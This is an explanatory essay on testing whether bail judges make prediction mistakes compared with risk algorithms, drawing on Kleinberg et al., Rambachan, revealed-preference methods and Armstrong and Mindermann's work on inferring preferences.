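The researchers use the lenient judges again to find out how much this could matter. Suppose that at some level of predicted risk, the most lenient judges release 70 out of 100 defendants and the algorithm would release 90. The researchers assume that 70 of the 90 would behave as predicted, because lenient judges release that many such defendants and the predictions hold for them. The other 20 might be people whom even a lenient judge would jail, so the researchers multiply their predicted risk by some number, capping the result at 100 percent.

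If these defendants are twice as risky as they look, the algorithm cuts missed court dates by 21 percent instead of 25. If they are three times as risky, it cuts them by 18 percent. In the worst case, where all of them would miss court, the paper reports a reduction of 14.4 percent with the same number of people in jail, which is 58 percent of the original gain. Alternatively, the jail population could fall by 18.5 percent with no more missed court dates, which is 44 percent of the original gain.

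These worst-case percentages do not match the rates that the paper prints beside them. The algorithm's rates are 10.5 missed court dates per 100 defendants, against 11.3 for the judges, and a jail share of 23.4 percent, against 26.4. These imply reductions of only about 7.5 and 11 percent. The algorithm does better than the judges on either set of numbers, because most of its gain comes from jailing high-risk people whom the judges released, and the court recorded how those people behaved.

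So even very good private information about who will miss court could not explain the whole gap. An omitted payoff could still explain all of it, because judges might have jailed or released people for reasons unrelated to whether they would appear in court. The researchers tested for several such reasons.

### Other crimes

Public safety is the most obvious other aim. People arrested for murder, rape or robbery made up 11.1 percent of the defendants whom judges jailed, but only 3.9 percent of those they released. Yet with other recorded characteristics held fixed, defendants charged with violent felonies had a predicted risk of missing court about 2.5 percentage points lower than other defendants. A judge who jails people charged with violent felonies to protect the public will therefore tend to score worse on missed court dates.

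If judges had been accepting more missed court dates to prevent crime, then following the algorithm instead should have led to more arrests for new crimes, particularly violent ones. The researchers estimated how several kinds of re-arrest would change if the algorithm jailed as many people as the judges did. They also trained a separate algorithm to predict each kind. The table shows the change from the judges' results.

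| Algorithm trained to predict | Missed court dates | Any re-arrest | Re-arrest for violent crime | Re-arrest for murder, rape or robbery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court dates | −24.7% | −11.1% | −15.0% | −13.3% |
| Any re-arrest | −15.0% | −17.7% | −30.9% | −40.9% |
| Re-arrest for violent crime | −2.5% | −9.1% | −43.2% | −57.2% |
| Re-arrest for murder, rape or robbery | −3.4% | −8.4% | −42.8% | −57.3% |

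Every number is negative, so the algorithm trained only on missed court dates also reduced all three kinds of re-arrest. It did so because the people most likely to skip court are also more likely to be arrested again. Of the released defendants in its riskiest 1 percent, 4.8 percent were re-arrested for murder, rape or robbery, compared with 1.9 percent of all released defendants. A judge who cared only about these four outcomes, in any mixture, would have done better using the algorithm's list.

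The last row shows how badly an evaluator could have gone wrong without this test. If judges cared only about murder, rape and robbery, and predicted them as well as the algorithm trained on them, their defendants would miss 11.0 court dates per 100, only slightly fewer than under the real judges. An evaluator with data only on missed court dates would recommend replacing these judges with the algorithm in the first row, which lowers that figure to 8.5. But the switch would double re-arrests for the three crimes, from about 0.6 to 1.2 per 100 defendants. Under the real judges the re-arrest figure was 1.4, so the same algorithm would not have increased it.

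The test is convincing for recorded crimes, but some of the numbers are less certain than they look. The algorithm releases some people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to estimate how often those people would be re-arrested. The worst-case calculation covered only missed court dates, and judges may know more about who is dangerous than about who will miss court. An arrest is also an imperfect measure of harm. A judge might jail a man because he is likely to threaten a witness, who would then be too frightened to call the police. The re-arrest data would not count that threat as a harm the judge had prevented.

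### The racial make-up of the jail

Judges might also release some high-risk defendants to limit how many Black and Hispanic people are jailed. An algorithm without data on race could still undo this effort, because criminal records and other characteristics are related to race. Its advantage over judges on missed court dates would then come partly from increasing racial disparity in who is jailed.

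Black defendants made up 48.8 percent of all defendants, 57.3 percent of those whom the judges jailed and 59.8 percent of those whom the algorithm would jail. The 2.5-point difference between judges and algorithm is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error on each figure is about 0.3, though Kleinberg and colleagues call the difference very small given the sampling variability. The Hispanic share of those jailed would be slightly lower under the algorithm than under the judges, and the combined Black and Hispanic share would rise from 88.9 to 90.1 percent.

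The more telling test removed this difference. The researchers ranked defendants by risk within each racial group and had the algorithm stop jailing Black and Hispanic defendants once it had jailed as many from each group as the judges had. If concern for equity had explained the judges' results, this rule should have eliminated much of the algorithm's advantage. Instead, the algorithm's reduction in missed court dates fell only from 24.68 percent to 24.64 percent.

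However, the judges' mix is a questionable standard of fairness. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) estimated the average risk of pretrial misconduct for each race in New York City. They attribute two-thirds of the gap between white and Black release rates to disparate impact, meaning that differences in risk do not explain that share. An algorithm that matches the judges could therefore reproduce this disparity.

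Kleinberg and colleagues also tried stricter rules. When they required equal release rates for all groups, the combined Black and Hispanic share of the jail population fell to 82.0 percent, the same as among defendants generally, and missed court dates still fell by 23.0 percent. Another rule capped each group's share of the jail population at its share among defendants or its share under the judges, whichever was lower. That reduced the combined share to 80.4 percent and cut missed court dates by 22.7 percent. The judges therefore did not have to choose between fewer missed court dates and a smaller racial disparity in jail.

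These rules control how many people from each group go to jail, but not which ones. A judge might think that a long arrest record is weaker evidence about someone from a heavily policed neighborhood, and that counting every arrest in full would be unfair. This judge would jail different Black defendants from the ones the algorithm picks, even if the total were the same. Under the tests, the disagreement would count as a mistake about risk, though it might be a considered view about fairness.

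### Full jails and money bail

A judge may want to jail a defendant when the jail has no room. Suppose the judge wants to release half of the defendants each day, but the jail is full on Monday and half empty on Tuesday. The judge has to release everyone on Monday and releases half on Tuesday, an average of 75 percent. An algorithm that releases 75 percent on both days then gets credit for jailing risky people on Monday, when there was no room for them.

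To remove this advantage, the researchers limited the algorithm to the judges' release rate in each three-month period and each borough. If judges had released risky defendants because jails were short of places, the algorithm's gain should have shrunk considerably, but it stayed at about 24 percent. This makes long spells of crowding an unlikely explanation, but a three-month average would not show a jail that filled for only a few days, as in the Monday and Tuesday example.

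Money bail also makes the judges' choices harder to interpret. Judges often set an amount that the defendant must pay to go free, so a defendant may be free because the judge overestimated how hard it would be to find the money, not because the judge misjudged the risk. The researchers therefore looked separately at defendants whom judges had released without requiring bail. In the riskiest 1 percent of this group, 59.2 percent missed court, slightly more than in the riskiest 1 percent of all released defendants.

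### Jobs and families

The law lets judges consider a defendant's job or family only as a clue to whether the defendant will return to court, but some judges may weigh them for other reasons. Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on either, so they could not run the tests they ran for crime and race. They cited a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which judges who received risk-based guidelines changed their decisions, as indirect evidence that the judges had not already been doing what they thought best.

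The comparison omits harm to jobs and families, but we can calculate how large that harm would have to be to cancel the algorithm's gain. Re-ranking prevents 2.8 missed court dates per 100 defendants. The judges jailed about 26 of every 100, so the algorithm can swap at most 26 people they jailed for 26 they released. Each swap would therefore have to do additional harm worth at least 2.8/26, or about 0.11, of a missed court date on average. With fewer swaps, each would have to do more harm.

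The 0.11 is an average over all exchanges, most of which probably don't involve a difference in family circumstances. If one exchange in five jails someone with a child to look after in place of someone without, the additional harm in each of those cases would have to be worth more than half a missed court date. Many people would say it is. But parents would also have to be much more common among the people the algorithm adds to the jail than among those it releases, and the data don't show whether they are.

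### The predicted judge

The researchers also tried to find out what was causing judges' errors. They trained a second algorithm to predict whether judges would jail a defendant, using the same recorded characteristics but no information about who later missed court. The result, which they call the "predicted judge," reflects how judges usually respond to a given age, charge and record, but not whatever made a judge treat one defendant differently from others with the same recorded characteristics.

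Economists often assume that these departures from the usual pattern reflect private information. If so, a judge who sees both the file and the defendant should do better than a model based on the file alone. To test this, the researchers started again with the people whom the most lenient judges had released and hypothetically jailed more of them, beginning with those judges were most likely to jail.

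The predicted judge did better than the real ones. When the second most lenient group jailed an additional 6.6 percentage points of defendants, missed court dates fell by 9.9 percent. The predicted judge would have reduced them by 13.4 percent with the same amount of jailing. For the strictest group, the figures were 30.7 and 39.9 percent. Across the four groups, the predicted judge closed between a third and a half of the gap between the judges and the algorithm trained on missed court dates. The national data showed a similar pattern.

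A model of many judges might do well simply because their individual errors cancel out. To check, Kleinberg and colleagues built a separate model for each judge who had heard at least 5,000 cases, trained only on that judge's decisions. These models also did better than the judges themselves. They conclude that the unrecorded factors "create noise, not signal," and suggest that judges may be swayed by their own mood or give too much weight to things like a defendant's appearance or eye contact.

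An example shows how a model can outperform the people it imitates. Suppose 50 defendants have long records and a 30 percent risk of missing court, and another 50 have short records and a 10 percent risk. The judge jails 30 of the first group and 10 of the second, choosing within each group according to mood. The 60 people released should miss about 20 × 0.30 + 40 × 0.10 = 10 court dates. The predicted judge, a model of the judge's decisions, captures only the general tendency to jail people with long records, so it fills all 40 places from the first group. The expected number of missed court dates falls to 10 × 0.30 + 50 × 0.10 = 8.

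But the same numbers could come from a judge who isn't moody. Suppose 20 of the defendants with long records are caring for a child, and the judge releases those 20 on purpose. The files don't mention children, so the predicted judge jails 40 people from the first group without taking childcare into account, including 16 of the 20 carers on average. Its decisions still lead to two fewer missed court dates than the real judge's. If the additional harm of jailing a carer is greater than that of 2/16, or 0.125, of a missed court date, the predicted judge makes worse decisions than the real one.

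The test gives good evidence that the unrecorded factors, taken together, did not help judges predict who would return to court, so the word "noise" is accurate only about missed court dates. Having a child at home could be a good reason to release someone even if it didn't help predict whether they would return. The researchers scored the predicted judge on missed court dates in New York, and on missed court dates or new arrests in the national data, so neither analysis could distinguish a judge's concern for children from a bad mood.

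Unrecorded factors also explain only part of the judges' worse performance. The predicted judge still did worse than the algorithm trained on missed court dates. Both use the same recorded characteristics, so the remaining gap comes from how judges usually weigh them. Judges treated low-risk defendants consistently, but the predicted chance of jail was high for some high-risk defendants and low for others. The researchers think that judges give too little weight to facts such as a defendant's criminal record. But a judge who considers jail disproportionate for a petty charge would also release some people with long records, knowing the risk.

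Seeing a judge decide the same case twice would help to show whether the decision came from mood or principle. A judge influenced by mood might jail a defendant one day and release an identical one the next, while a judge who was protecting children would release a child's carer both times. The New York records contain only one decision for each case.

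## When can choices be shown to be mistaken without knowing what the person values?

Kleinberg and colleagues tested other possible aims one at a time, from public safety to jail crowding, so a skeptic can always suggest one more. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan (2022) instead asked whether any values in a wide class, together with any private information, could make a judge's decisions sensible. If none could, the judge is making prediction mistakes, and we can say so without knowing what the judge values. Otherwise, we can't tell from the records whether the judge is making such mistakes.

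### Wrong answers that are not mistakes

The idea comes from laboratory experiments on perception. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzes one in which people saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. Both were equally likely, and a right answer improved the person's chance of winning a cash prize. When the reward was smallest, people were right only 67 percent of the time.

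Their errors are consistent with making good use of the little they had managed to see. In 57 of every 100 rounds they answered "49," which was right in 37 and wrong in 20. If they had answered "51" in all of those rounds, they would have been right in only 20. Switching all their "51" answers to "49" would also have made their results worse.

Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, proved that this check is all there is to test. Let *P*(*a*, *s*) be the share of rounds in which the person chose *a* and the truth was *s*, and let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the payoff. The choices fit someone who reasons correctly from some private information exactly when, for every action *a* and every alternative *b*,

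Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *P*(*a*, *s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*) ≥ Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *P*(*a*, *s*) × *u*(*b*, *s*).

The left side is what the person earned in the rounds where they chose *a*, and the right side is what they would have earned by choosing *b* in all those rounds. Researchers can compare the two without knowing what the person saw.

The test requires knowing the truth in every round and the payoff for every answer. Researchers know both in a laboratory, but court records show outcomes only for released defendants, and they don't show how much a judge minds a missed court date. Rambachan extended the test to cover all the payoffs in a given class that a judge might have and all the values the missing outcomes might take.

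Rambachan's standard is also stricter in one respect, because it assumes that a judge knows everything in the recorded file. A judge who skims the file and overlooks a string of missed hearings can fail his test, whereas people in the ball experiment who barely look at the screen make no mistake as long as they use what they saw. (Participants do look harder when more is at stake, and were right 75 percent of the time when the reward was 19 times as large.) The stricter standard is useful here because a decision aid could correct the mistake of overlooking something in the file.

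### Dividing the file in two

Rambachan divides the recorded characteristics into two sets. Some may affect what the judge values. A judge may be more lenient toward young people, harsher toward people charged with violent crimes, or prejudiced against Black defendants. The test allows for all of these because it checks whether a judge's values could explain the decisions, not whether those values are good. The remaining characteristics, such as past missed court dates, may affect the judge's estimate of the risk but not what the judge values. This assumption is called the exclusion restriction. Rambachan also assumes that private information affects only predictions.

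The judge weighs two harms, releasing someone who then misses court and jailing someone who would have come. As in the earlier bail example, the relative size of these harms sets a cutoff, and the judge jails people whose risk of missing court is above it. Rambachan lets the cutoff be anything from 0 to 100 percent and vary in any way with the value-relevant characteristics. For example, a judge could have a cutoff of 15 percent for older defendants charged with felonies and 60 percent for young defendants charged with misdemeanors.

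### The main inequality

Suppose a judge releases defendants of some kind only if their risk of missing court is 30 percent or less, given all that the judge knows, and jails the rest. Then no more than 30 percent of any group of these released defendants should miss court, apart from chance variation, no matter how a researcher forms the groups. By the same reasoning, at least 30 percent of any group of jailed defendants of that kind would have missed court if released.

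The researcher doesn't know the cutoff, but can still check whether one exists. Among cases alike in the value-relevant characteristics, no released group may have a higher observed failure rate than the highest possible failure rate of any detained group. In symbols, let *v* stand for the value-relevant characteristics, and let *x* and *x*′ be any two combinations of the others. Then

*R*(*v*, *x*) ≤ *D*<sub>max</sub>(*v*, *x*′),

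where *R* is the observed failure rate among released defendants and *D*<sub>max</sub> is the highest rate that the jailed defendants could have had. Rambachan calls a violation a misranking.

Suppose the court records which defendants care for a child, and the researcher treats this as value-relevant. The judge released some carers who had missed court before, and 40 percent of them missed it again. The judge also jailed some carers who had never missed court, at most 25 percent of whom would have missed it if released. No single cutoff for jailing carers justifies both choices, because releasing the first group requires a cutoff of at least 40 percent and jailing the second requires one of at most 25 percent.

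No weight on carers can justify this choice. Suppose the judge jails people without children when their risk is above 20 percent, and let *k* again be the extra harm of jailing a carer, so that the cutoff for carers is 0.20 + *k*. Releasing the carers with past missed dates requires *k* to be at least 0.20, but jailing the other carers requires it to be at most 0.05. A judge who cares more about children should be more lenient toward both groups.

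The judge could also have done better without learning anything new. Jailing 20 randomly chosen carers from those released with past missed dates, and releasing 20 of the jailed carers who had none, would keep the number of carers in jail the same. We can expect this swap to prevent 20 × 0.40 = 8 missed court dates and add at most 20 × 0.25 = 5.

Private information doesn't justify the judge's choices either, because the failure rate already reflects whatever the judge knew. If the judge had been able to tell which carers with bad records had since become reliable, the judge would have released those people, and fewer than 40 percent of the released group would have missed court.

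Rambachan also proved the converse. If the inequality holds for every pair of groups, we can choose a cutoff between the released and detained rates and invent private information that would lead a careful judge to the same decisions. The judge might still predict badly, but we can't tell from these records.

### When no mistake can be shown

Rambachan's impossibility result describes two situations in which the test can't find a mistake, however strange the decisions are.

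Mistakes are hard to show when every recorded characteristic may affect the judge's values. Each combination of characteristics then has its own cutoff, so the researcher can't compare carers who have missed court with carers who haven't. The judge might mind jailing people more if they have a bad record. Few people would believe this, but only an assumption about values rules it out. The researcher could still compare people whose files are identical, but this would show a mistake only if the jailed ones were certain to be safer than the released ones.

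Choices also cannot be shown to be mistaken when nothing limits the missing outcomes. If every jailed carer might have missed court, the highest possible failure rate among them is 100 percent, and no released group can exceed that. The judge might have had perfect private information about everyone in jail.

Researchers therefore need both an exclusion restriction and an informative limit on the missing outcomes. Choosing the right outcome isn't enough. Rambachan points out that even if the judge cares only about missed court dates and needless jailing, the judge could weigh them differently for different defendants in ways that explain any pattern of decisions.

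### Limits from lenient judges

When cases are assigned to judges quasi-randomly, the most lenient judges' cases can provide the limit on missing outcomes. Suppose similar groups of carers who have never missed a court date come before different judges. The most lenient judges release 95 of every 100, and 10 of those 95 miss court. The other five are in jail, and at worst all five would have missed court if released. So at most 15 of every 100 such carers would miss court if everyone were released.

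The judge we are testing releases only 60 of every 100 defendants, and five of those 60 miss court. So at most 15 − 5 = 10 of the 40 in jail would miss court if released, which is the 25 percent used above.

This calculation requires only that the carers who come before different judges are alike. It counts everyone the lenient judges jailed as a possible failure, so it doesn't need the earlier bail study's assumption that lenient and strict judges are equally good at assessing people.

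The limit is loose wherever even lenient judges jail many people. But the test needs a tight limit mainly for low-risk defendants, and lenient judges release most of them.

*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) proves that an evaluator who sets the rules in advance can design a test that identifies the better of two decision makers, even if nobody ever sees the outcomes of the options they reject. But the test necessarily makes their decisions worse. Studying old court records avoids this problem because those decisions have already been made.

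### Twenty-five New York judges

Rambachan applied the test to the New York records that Kleinberg and colleagues had used, but he examined each judge separately. He argues that comparing an algorithm with the pooled decisions of many judges reveals mistakes only under strong assumptions. All the judges must have the same values and equally good private information, and their values must not depend on the defendant's characteristics.

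Suppose one judge jails everyone with a risk above 40 percent, and another jails everyone above 15 percent. The pooled records show people with a 35 percent risk going free while people with a 20 percent risk go to jail, even though neither judge has misjudged anyone's risk. A court might well still object to treating defendants so differently, and an algorithm could help it be consistent.

Rambachan restricted the data to Black and white defendants and to courtrooms and periods with enough cases, which left 569,256 cases. He tested the 25 busiest judges, who had each heard at least 5,000 of them.

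Even that many cases are too few to compare every type of defendant, because reducing each recorded fact to a yes or no still leaves 134,062 combinations, with about four cases in each. Rambachan therefore trained a model to predict missed court dates, using defendants whom other judges had released, and sorted each judge's defendants into ten bands of predicted risk. He then compared released defendants in the five riskier bands with jailed defendants in the five safer ones.

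The model is only moderately accurate. Given one released defendant who missed court and one who didn't, it assigns the higher risk to the one who missed court about 69 percent of the time. This limited accuracy makes the test weaker but not unfair to the judges, because a judge who passes for every detailed group would also pass for any broader grouping.

Rambachan tried four assumptions about which characteristics might affect values. Testing 25 faultless judges at the usual 5 percent standard would be expected to flag about one of them by chance, so the figures in the table are corrected to keep the chance of wrongly flagging even one judge at 5 percent. The last column comes from Rambachan and Ludwig's *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (2024), which repeated the test with a broader outcome, either a missed court date or a new arrest.

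| Characteristics that may affect values | Judges who fail, before correction | Judges who fail, after correction | Judges who fail with the broader outcome, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% | 76% |
| Race | 48% | 24% | 72% |
| Race and age (over 25 or not) | 48% | 20% | 64% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% | 92% |

For missed court dates, the lowest corrected share of judges found to make mistakes is 20 percent, or five of the 25 judges. Rambachan (2024), the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, also puts the share at 20 percent or more. This is a minimum because the other 20 judges may be making mistakes that the test can't detect. The figure covers only the 25 busiest judges, not the other 240 in the data.

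In the last row, more judges fail the test when felony charges as well as race may affect their values (32 percent) than when only race may (24 percent). This is odd, because letting more characteristics affect values allows more explanations for a judge's choices, so it should never make the test harder to pass. The likely reason is that Rambachan sorted defendants into new risk bands for each version, and some groupings reveal misrankings better than others. We can therefore learn little from the difference about how judges view felony charges.

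The much higher failure rates for the broader outcome don't necessarily show more mistakes, because a judge who followed New York law and ignored the risk of a new arrest could fail the broader test without making any mistake.

The opposite worry is that judges were protecting the public despite the law. Rambachan and Ludwig treated missed court dates, non-violent re-arrests and violent re-arrests as three separate outcomes, and again found that at least 20 percent of judges failed the test. However, the general formula in Rambachan's 2022 paper scales the payoffs so that each outcome counts equally and only their expected total matters. If the test relies on that formula, it doesn't cover a judge who thinks violence is far worse than a missed hearing. Such a judge might release a shoplifter with a 45 percent chance of missing court and jail a man with a 20 percent chance of committing a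 violent crime. The test would flag this as a misranking, though many people would make the same choice.

### Too little reaction to risk

Failing the test shows that something is wrong with a judge's predictions, but not what. Rambachan therefore estimated how strongly the beliefs implied by the judges' decisions responded to risk.

Rambachan compared odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose one defendant has an 80 percent risk of missing court and another has a 20 percent risk. Their odds are 4 and 1/4, a 16-fold difference. If a judge believes the risks are 67 and 33 percent, the odds are about 2 and 1/2, only a fourfold difference. The judge's beliefs then vary a quarter as much as the truth, which he calls underreaction. The ratio would be the same if the judge believed the risks were 75 and 43 percent, so it measures how well the judge distinguishes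 the two defendants, not whether the judge is too optimistic or pessimistic overall.

For judges who had failed the test, he compared the riskiest tenth of defendants with the safest tenth. Wherever the data were informative, the estimates showed that these judges underreacted, acting as if the two groups were more alike in risk than they were. Inattention to the file could cause this, but he did not test for particular causes.

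For every judge who failed, the largest misranking involved the two safest or two riskiest bands. Most of these misrankings concerned Black defendants, including 75 percent when race and age could affect values. The checks for quasi-random assignment held up in every subgroup except young Black defendants, so the limits on missing outcomes are less secure for them.

Rambachan and Ludwig add that all the judges passed when the test covered only the six middle bands. Defendants in those bands differ less in risk, so misrankings are smaller and harder to detect, and passing doesn't show that the judges predict well there. The smaller differences in risk also partly explain why the largest misrankings turned up at the extremes.

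They also estimated how common the mistakes were by finding the smallest share of a judge's cases they had to set aside for the rest to make sense. Among judges who failed before the correction, with race and age allowed to affect values, the median share was 31 percent, and the range was 6 to 42 percent.

### Replacing some decisions or all of them

If judges make mistakes mainly at the extremes, a court might use an algorithm only in those cases. Rambachan compared this with replacing the judges entirely. He scored each policy by two harms, missed court dates and the jailing of people who would have come to court, and varied how much the second counted relative to the first. The missing outcomes leave a range of possible scores for each policy, so he compared the policies by their lowest possible scores.

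Fully automating the decisions of judges who had failed the test improved the score for most weights. But when needless jailing was counted as 0.3 to 0.8 times as bad as a missed court date, full automation either didn't improve the score or lowered it, by up to 25 percent.

Fully replacing judges with the algorithm corrects prediction mistakes, but it also discards the judges' private information and replaces their values with the policymaker's. In the range of weights where the algorithm did badly, its release rate was closest to the judges' own. This suggests that some of its gains at other weights came from being stricter or more lenient, as the policymaker preferred, rather than from predicting better.

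Using the algorithm only for the two safest and two riskiest bands avoided most of this trade-off. It did at least as well as the judges at every weight, and up to 20 percent better at some. But fully replacing judges who had passed the test made the score worse over a range of weights.

Rambachan writes that automating decisions where judges make prediction mistakes can be "a free lunch." That was true on his measure, which counts only missed court dates and needless jailing. If judges were releasing people in the highest-risk groups because they care for children, the algorithm would jail some of them, and the measure would not include the harm to their children.

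### Aims tied to facts outside the file

The method's main limit is that it can consider only values that depend on recorded characteristics. If a case file doesn't mention children, for example, the researcher can't test whether concern for children explains the judge's decisions.

In the earlier example of the court with 25 jail places, the judge jailed a group with a 20 percent risk of missing court and released 25 carers with a 32 percent risk. Suppose the data don't record who is a carer, and lenient judges' cases show that at most 25 percent of the jailed group would have missed court. The judge fails the test because the carers' 32 percent risk is above that limit. Failing the test reflects a real mistake if the judge thought the carers' risk was 15 percent, but not if the judge knew their true risk and released them for their children's sake.

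Recording carer status would keep the researcher from wrongly judging the second judge mistaken, but it would also keep the researcher from detecting the first judge's mistakes. Once the researcher allows carers to have their own cutoff, released carers can be compared only with jailed carers, and neither judge jailed any.

Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that unrecorded family circumstances could undermine their conclusions if those circumstances make a defendant more likely to miss court and also make jail more harmful, as with these carers. But the same problem can arise when carers are no riskier than anyone else. Suppose a judge jails carers only if their risk of missing court is above 35 percent, and jails others if it is above 25 percent. Among defendants with a 32 percent risk, and among those with a 27 percent risk, the judge releases the carers and jails the rest. A researcher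 who can't see who has children finds that released people in the first group missed court at a rate of 32 percent, while jailed people in the second would have missed it at a rate of 27 percent. If the limits on the missing outcomes are tight enough, the judge fails the test despite having predicted every risk correctly.

The size of a misranking shows how much an unrecorded aim would have to explain. If 40 percent of a released group miss court, and at most 25 percent of a jailed group would have, the judge's cutoff must have been at least 15 percentage points higher, on average, for the people released. An unrecorded aim could account for that gap only if it were strong.

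Rambachan offers three ways to defend an exclusion restriction. The weakest is to cite precedent. For example, economists often assume that doctors value the same things for every patient and that a patient's characteristics affect only the diagnosis. But a common assumption among researchers is poor evidence of what doctors and judges care about.

Another check is to vary the assumption and see whether the conclusion changes, as he did with race, age and felony charges. Each time, at least 20 percent of judges still failed, so the result is hard to attribute to leniency toward the young or harshness toward people charged with felonies. But researchers can do this only with characteristics recorded in their data.

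The remaining defense is that some characteristics should not affect a judge's values, whether or not they do. New York's narrow bail rule at the time of these cases supports this, though the state changed its bail law substantially in 2019. If so, a judge who fails the test has either misjudged the risk or pursued an aim that the law did not allow. A court may have reason to correct both, but a more accurate risk score would change only the decisions of a judge who had misjudged the risk.

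## Can people's values be recovered from their choices?

When a judge passes Rambachan's test, at least one set of values could explain the judge's decisions. If we knew the judge's actual values, such as how much the judge minds jailing a carer, we could fill in the omitted payoff and compare the judge with an algorithm on everything the judge cares about. Inferring what people value from what they choose is called revealed preference. The economist Paul Samuelson developed the idea to study consumers. For example, someone who buys tea when coffee costs the same presumably likes tea at least as much.

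### From a choice to a weight

Suppose there is one jail place left and two defendants. The judge knows that one, a carer, has a 32 percent risk of missing court, and that the other, who has no children, has a 20 percent risk. The judge jails the one without children. This adds 0.12 expected missed appearances, which the judge thought was worth it, so the judge must consider the extra harm of jailing a carer, *k*, to be at least as bad as 0.12 missed appearances.

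Choices to jail the carer set an upper limit on *k*. If the same judge would jail a carer with a 45 percent risk rather than a childless defendant with a 20 percent risk, then *k* is at most 0.25. With enough choices of both kinds, the upper and lower limits approach a single number.

This method treats every choice by a judge who knows the risks as correct. If the judge gives up some court appearances, we infer that the judge gained something worth at least as much. The inference is therefore only as reliable as the claim that the judge knew the risks.

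### A range of possible weights

In real cases, researchers don't know exactly what risk a judge had in mind, because the judge may have private information. Rambachan shows that they can still find a range. He weights the two harms, a missed court date and the jailing of someone who would have come, so that the weights add up to 1. The judge's risk cutoff for jailing someone then equals the weight on needless jailing. For example, a cutoff of 25 percent means that needless jailing counts for 0.25 and a missed date for 0.75, or three times as much.

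For defendants who share the value-relevant characteristics *v*, the cutoff must satisfy

max<sub>*x*</sub> *R*(*v*, *x*) ≤ cutoff(*v*) ≤ min<sub>*x*′</sub> *D*<sub>max</sub>(*v*, *x*′),

where *R* is again the failure rate of a released group and *D*<sub>max</sub> the highest possible failure rate of a jailed group. The test for mistakes asks whether any number fits between these limits. If some do, each of them is a weight the judge might hold.

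Suppose that among the carers a judge released, the riskiest group missed court 22 percent of the time, and that the safest group of jailed carers would have missed it at most 35 percent of the time. The judge's cutoff for carers is then between 22 and 35 percent, so the judge regards needlessly jailing a carer as 0.28 to 0.54 times as bad as a missed court date. If the cutoff for other defendants is between 15 and 20 percent, the judge regards needlessly jailing one of them as 0.18 to 0.25 times as bad. Provided the judge estimates risks correctly, the judge puts more weight on a carer's freedom, anywhere from slightly more to about three times as much.

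*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that choices in hard cases do the most to narrow the range of values a decision-maker might hold. No government would quarantine a traveler who has a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease, so letting the traveler go free reveals nothing about the government's values. If the traveler has some symptoms and no test result, a government that cares more about freedom of movement may decide differently from one that cares more about public health.

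Laidlaw and Russell prove that, to find the weight to within *ε* with a chance of failure no greater than *δ*, it is enough to observe

ln(2/*δ*) / (*d* × *ε*)

decisions, where *d* measures how common cases near the cutoff are. If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, *d* is 1, and 185 decisions locate the weight to within 0.02 with 95 percent confidence. If cases near the cutoff are a tenth as common, it takes 1,845. If the right decision is always obvious, no number of decisions is enough. The formula also assumes that the researcher knows the risk in each case and that the decision maker estimates it correctly.

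### The same choices from different beliefs

These methods attribute whatever correct beliefs can't explain to values. Suppose a judge has the same cutoff of 18 percent for everyone, but underestimates every carer's risk by 12 percentage points. This judge releases carers whose true risk is as high as 30 percent. The decisions look consistent, so the judge passes the test for mistakes, and a researcher concludes that the judge puts a weight of about 0.30 on a carer's freedom, when the judge actually gives carers no special weight.

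Computer scientists face the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behavior. A reward function scores each action in each situation, and researchers usually assume that people act to maximize their total score. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this field with a branch of economics that separately developed much the same mathematics. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

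Even if people are perfectly rational, many reward functions fit the same behavior. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often people take it. This reward function fits any behavior perfectly, but it amounts to assuming that people like whatever they usually do, and it can badly mispredict what they would do if circumstances changed.

Economists often get around this by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities and by fixing the reward for one option in advance. If the fixed reward is wrong, the estimated rewards for the other options will be wrong too, even though the model still fits the behavior. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments reveals their rewards up to a constant, but that proof, too, assumes that the person acts rationally.

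### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn about people's values without assuming that people are rational. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function *R*, which is what the person values, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into actions. The planner includes the person's skill, false beliefs and biases. The planner and reward function together produce a policy, *π* = *p*(*R*), which specifies what the person would do in every situation. To make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer knows *π* perfectly and has to work out *p* and *R* from it.

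Every reward function *R* is compatible with the behavior *π*, because we can pair *R* with a planner that ignores it and always produces *π*. An AI that tries to serve the person could therefore serve them badly. However it acts, some compatible reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Choosing the simplest explanation does little to rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits the behavior can be used to compute *π*, so no pair can be much simpler than *π*, and at least three absurd pairs are hardly more complicated. The table applies them to a judge who releases high-risk carers.

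| Planner | Reward function | What this would mean for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and always produces *π* | 0 for everything | The judge cares about nothing and releases carers out of habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The judge values each decision for its own sake, whatever it leads to |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The judge hates every one of these decisions and always makes the worst choice |

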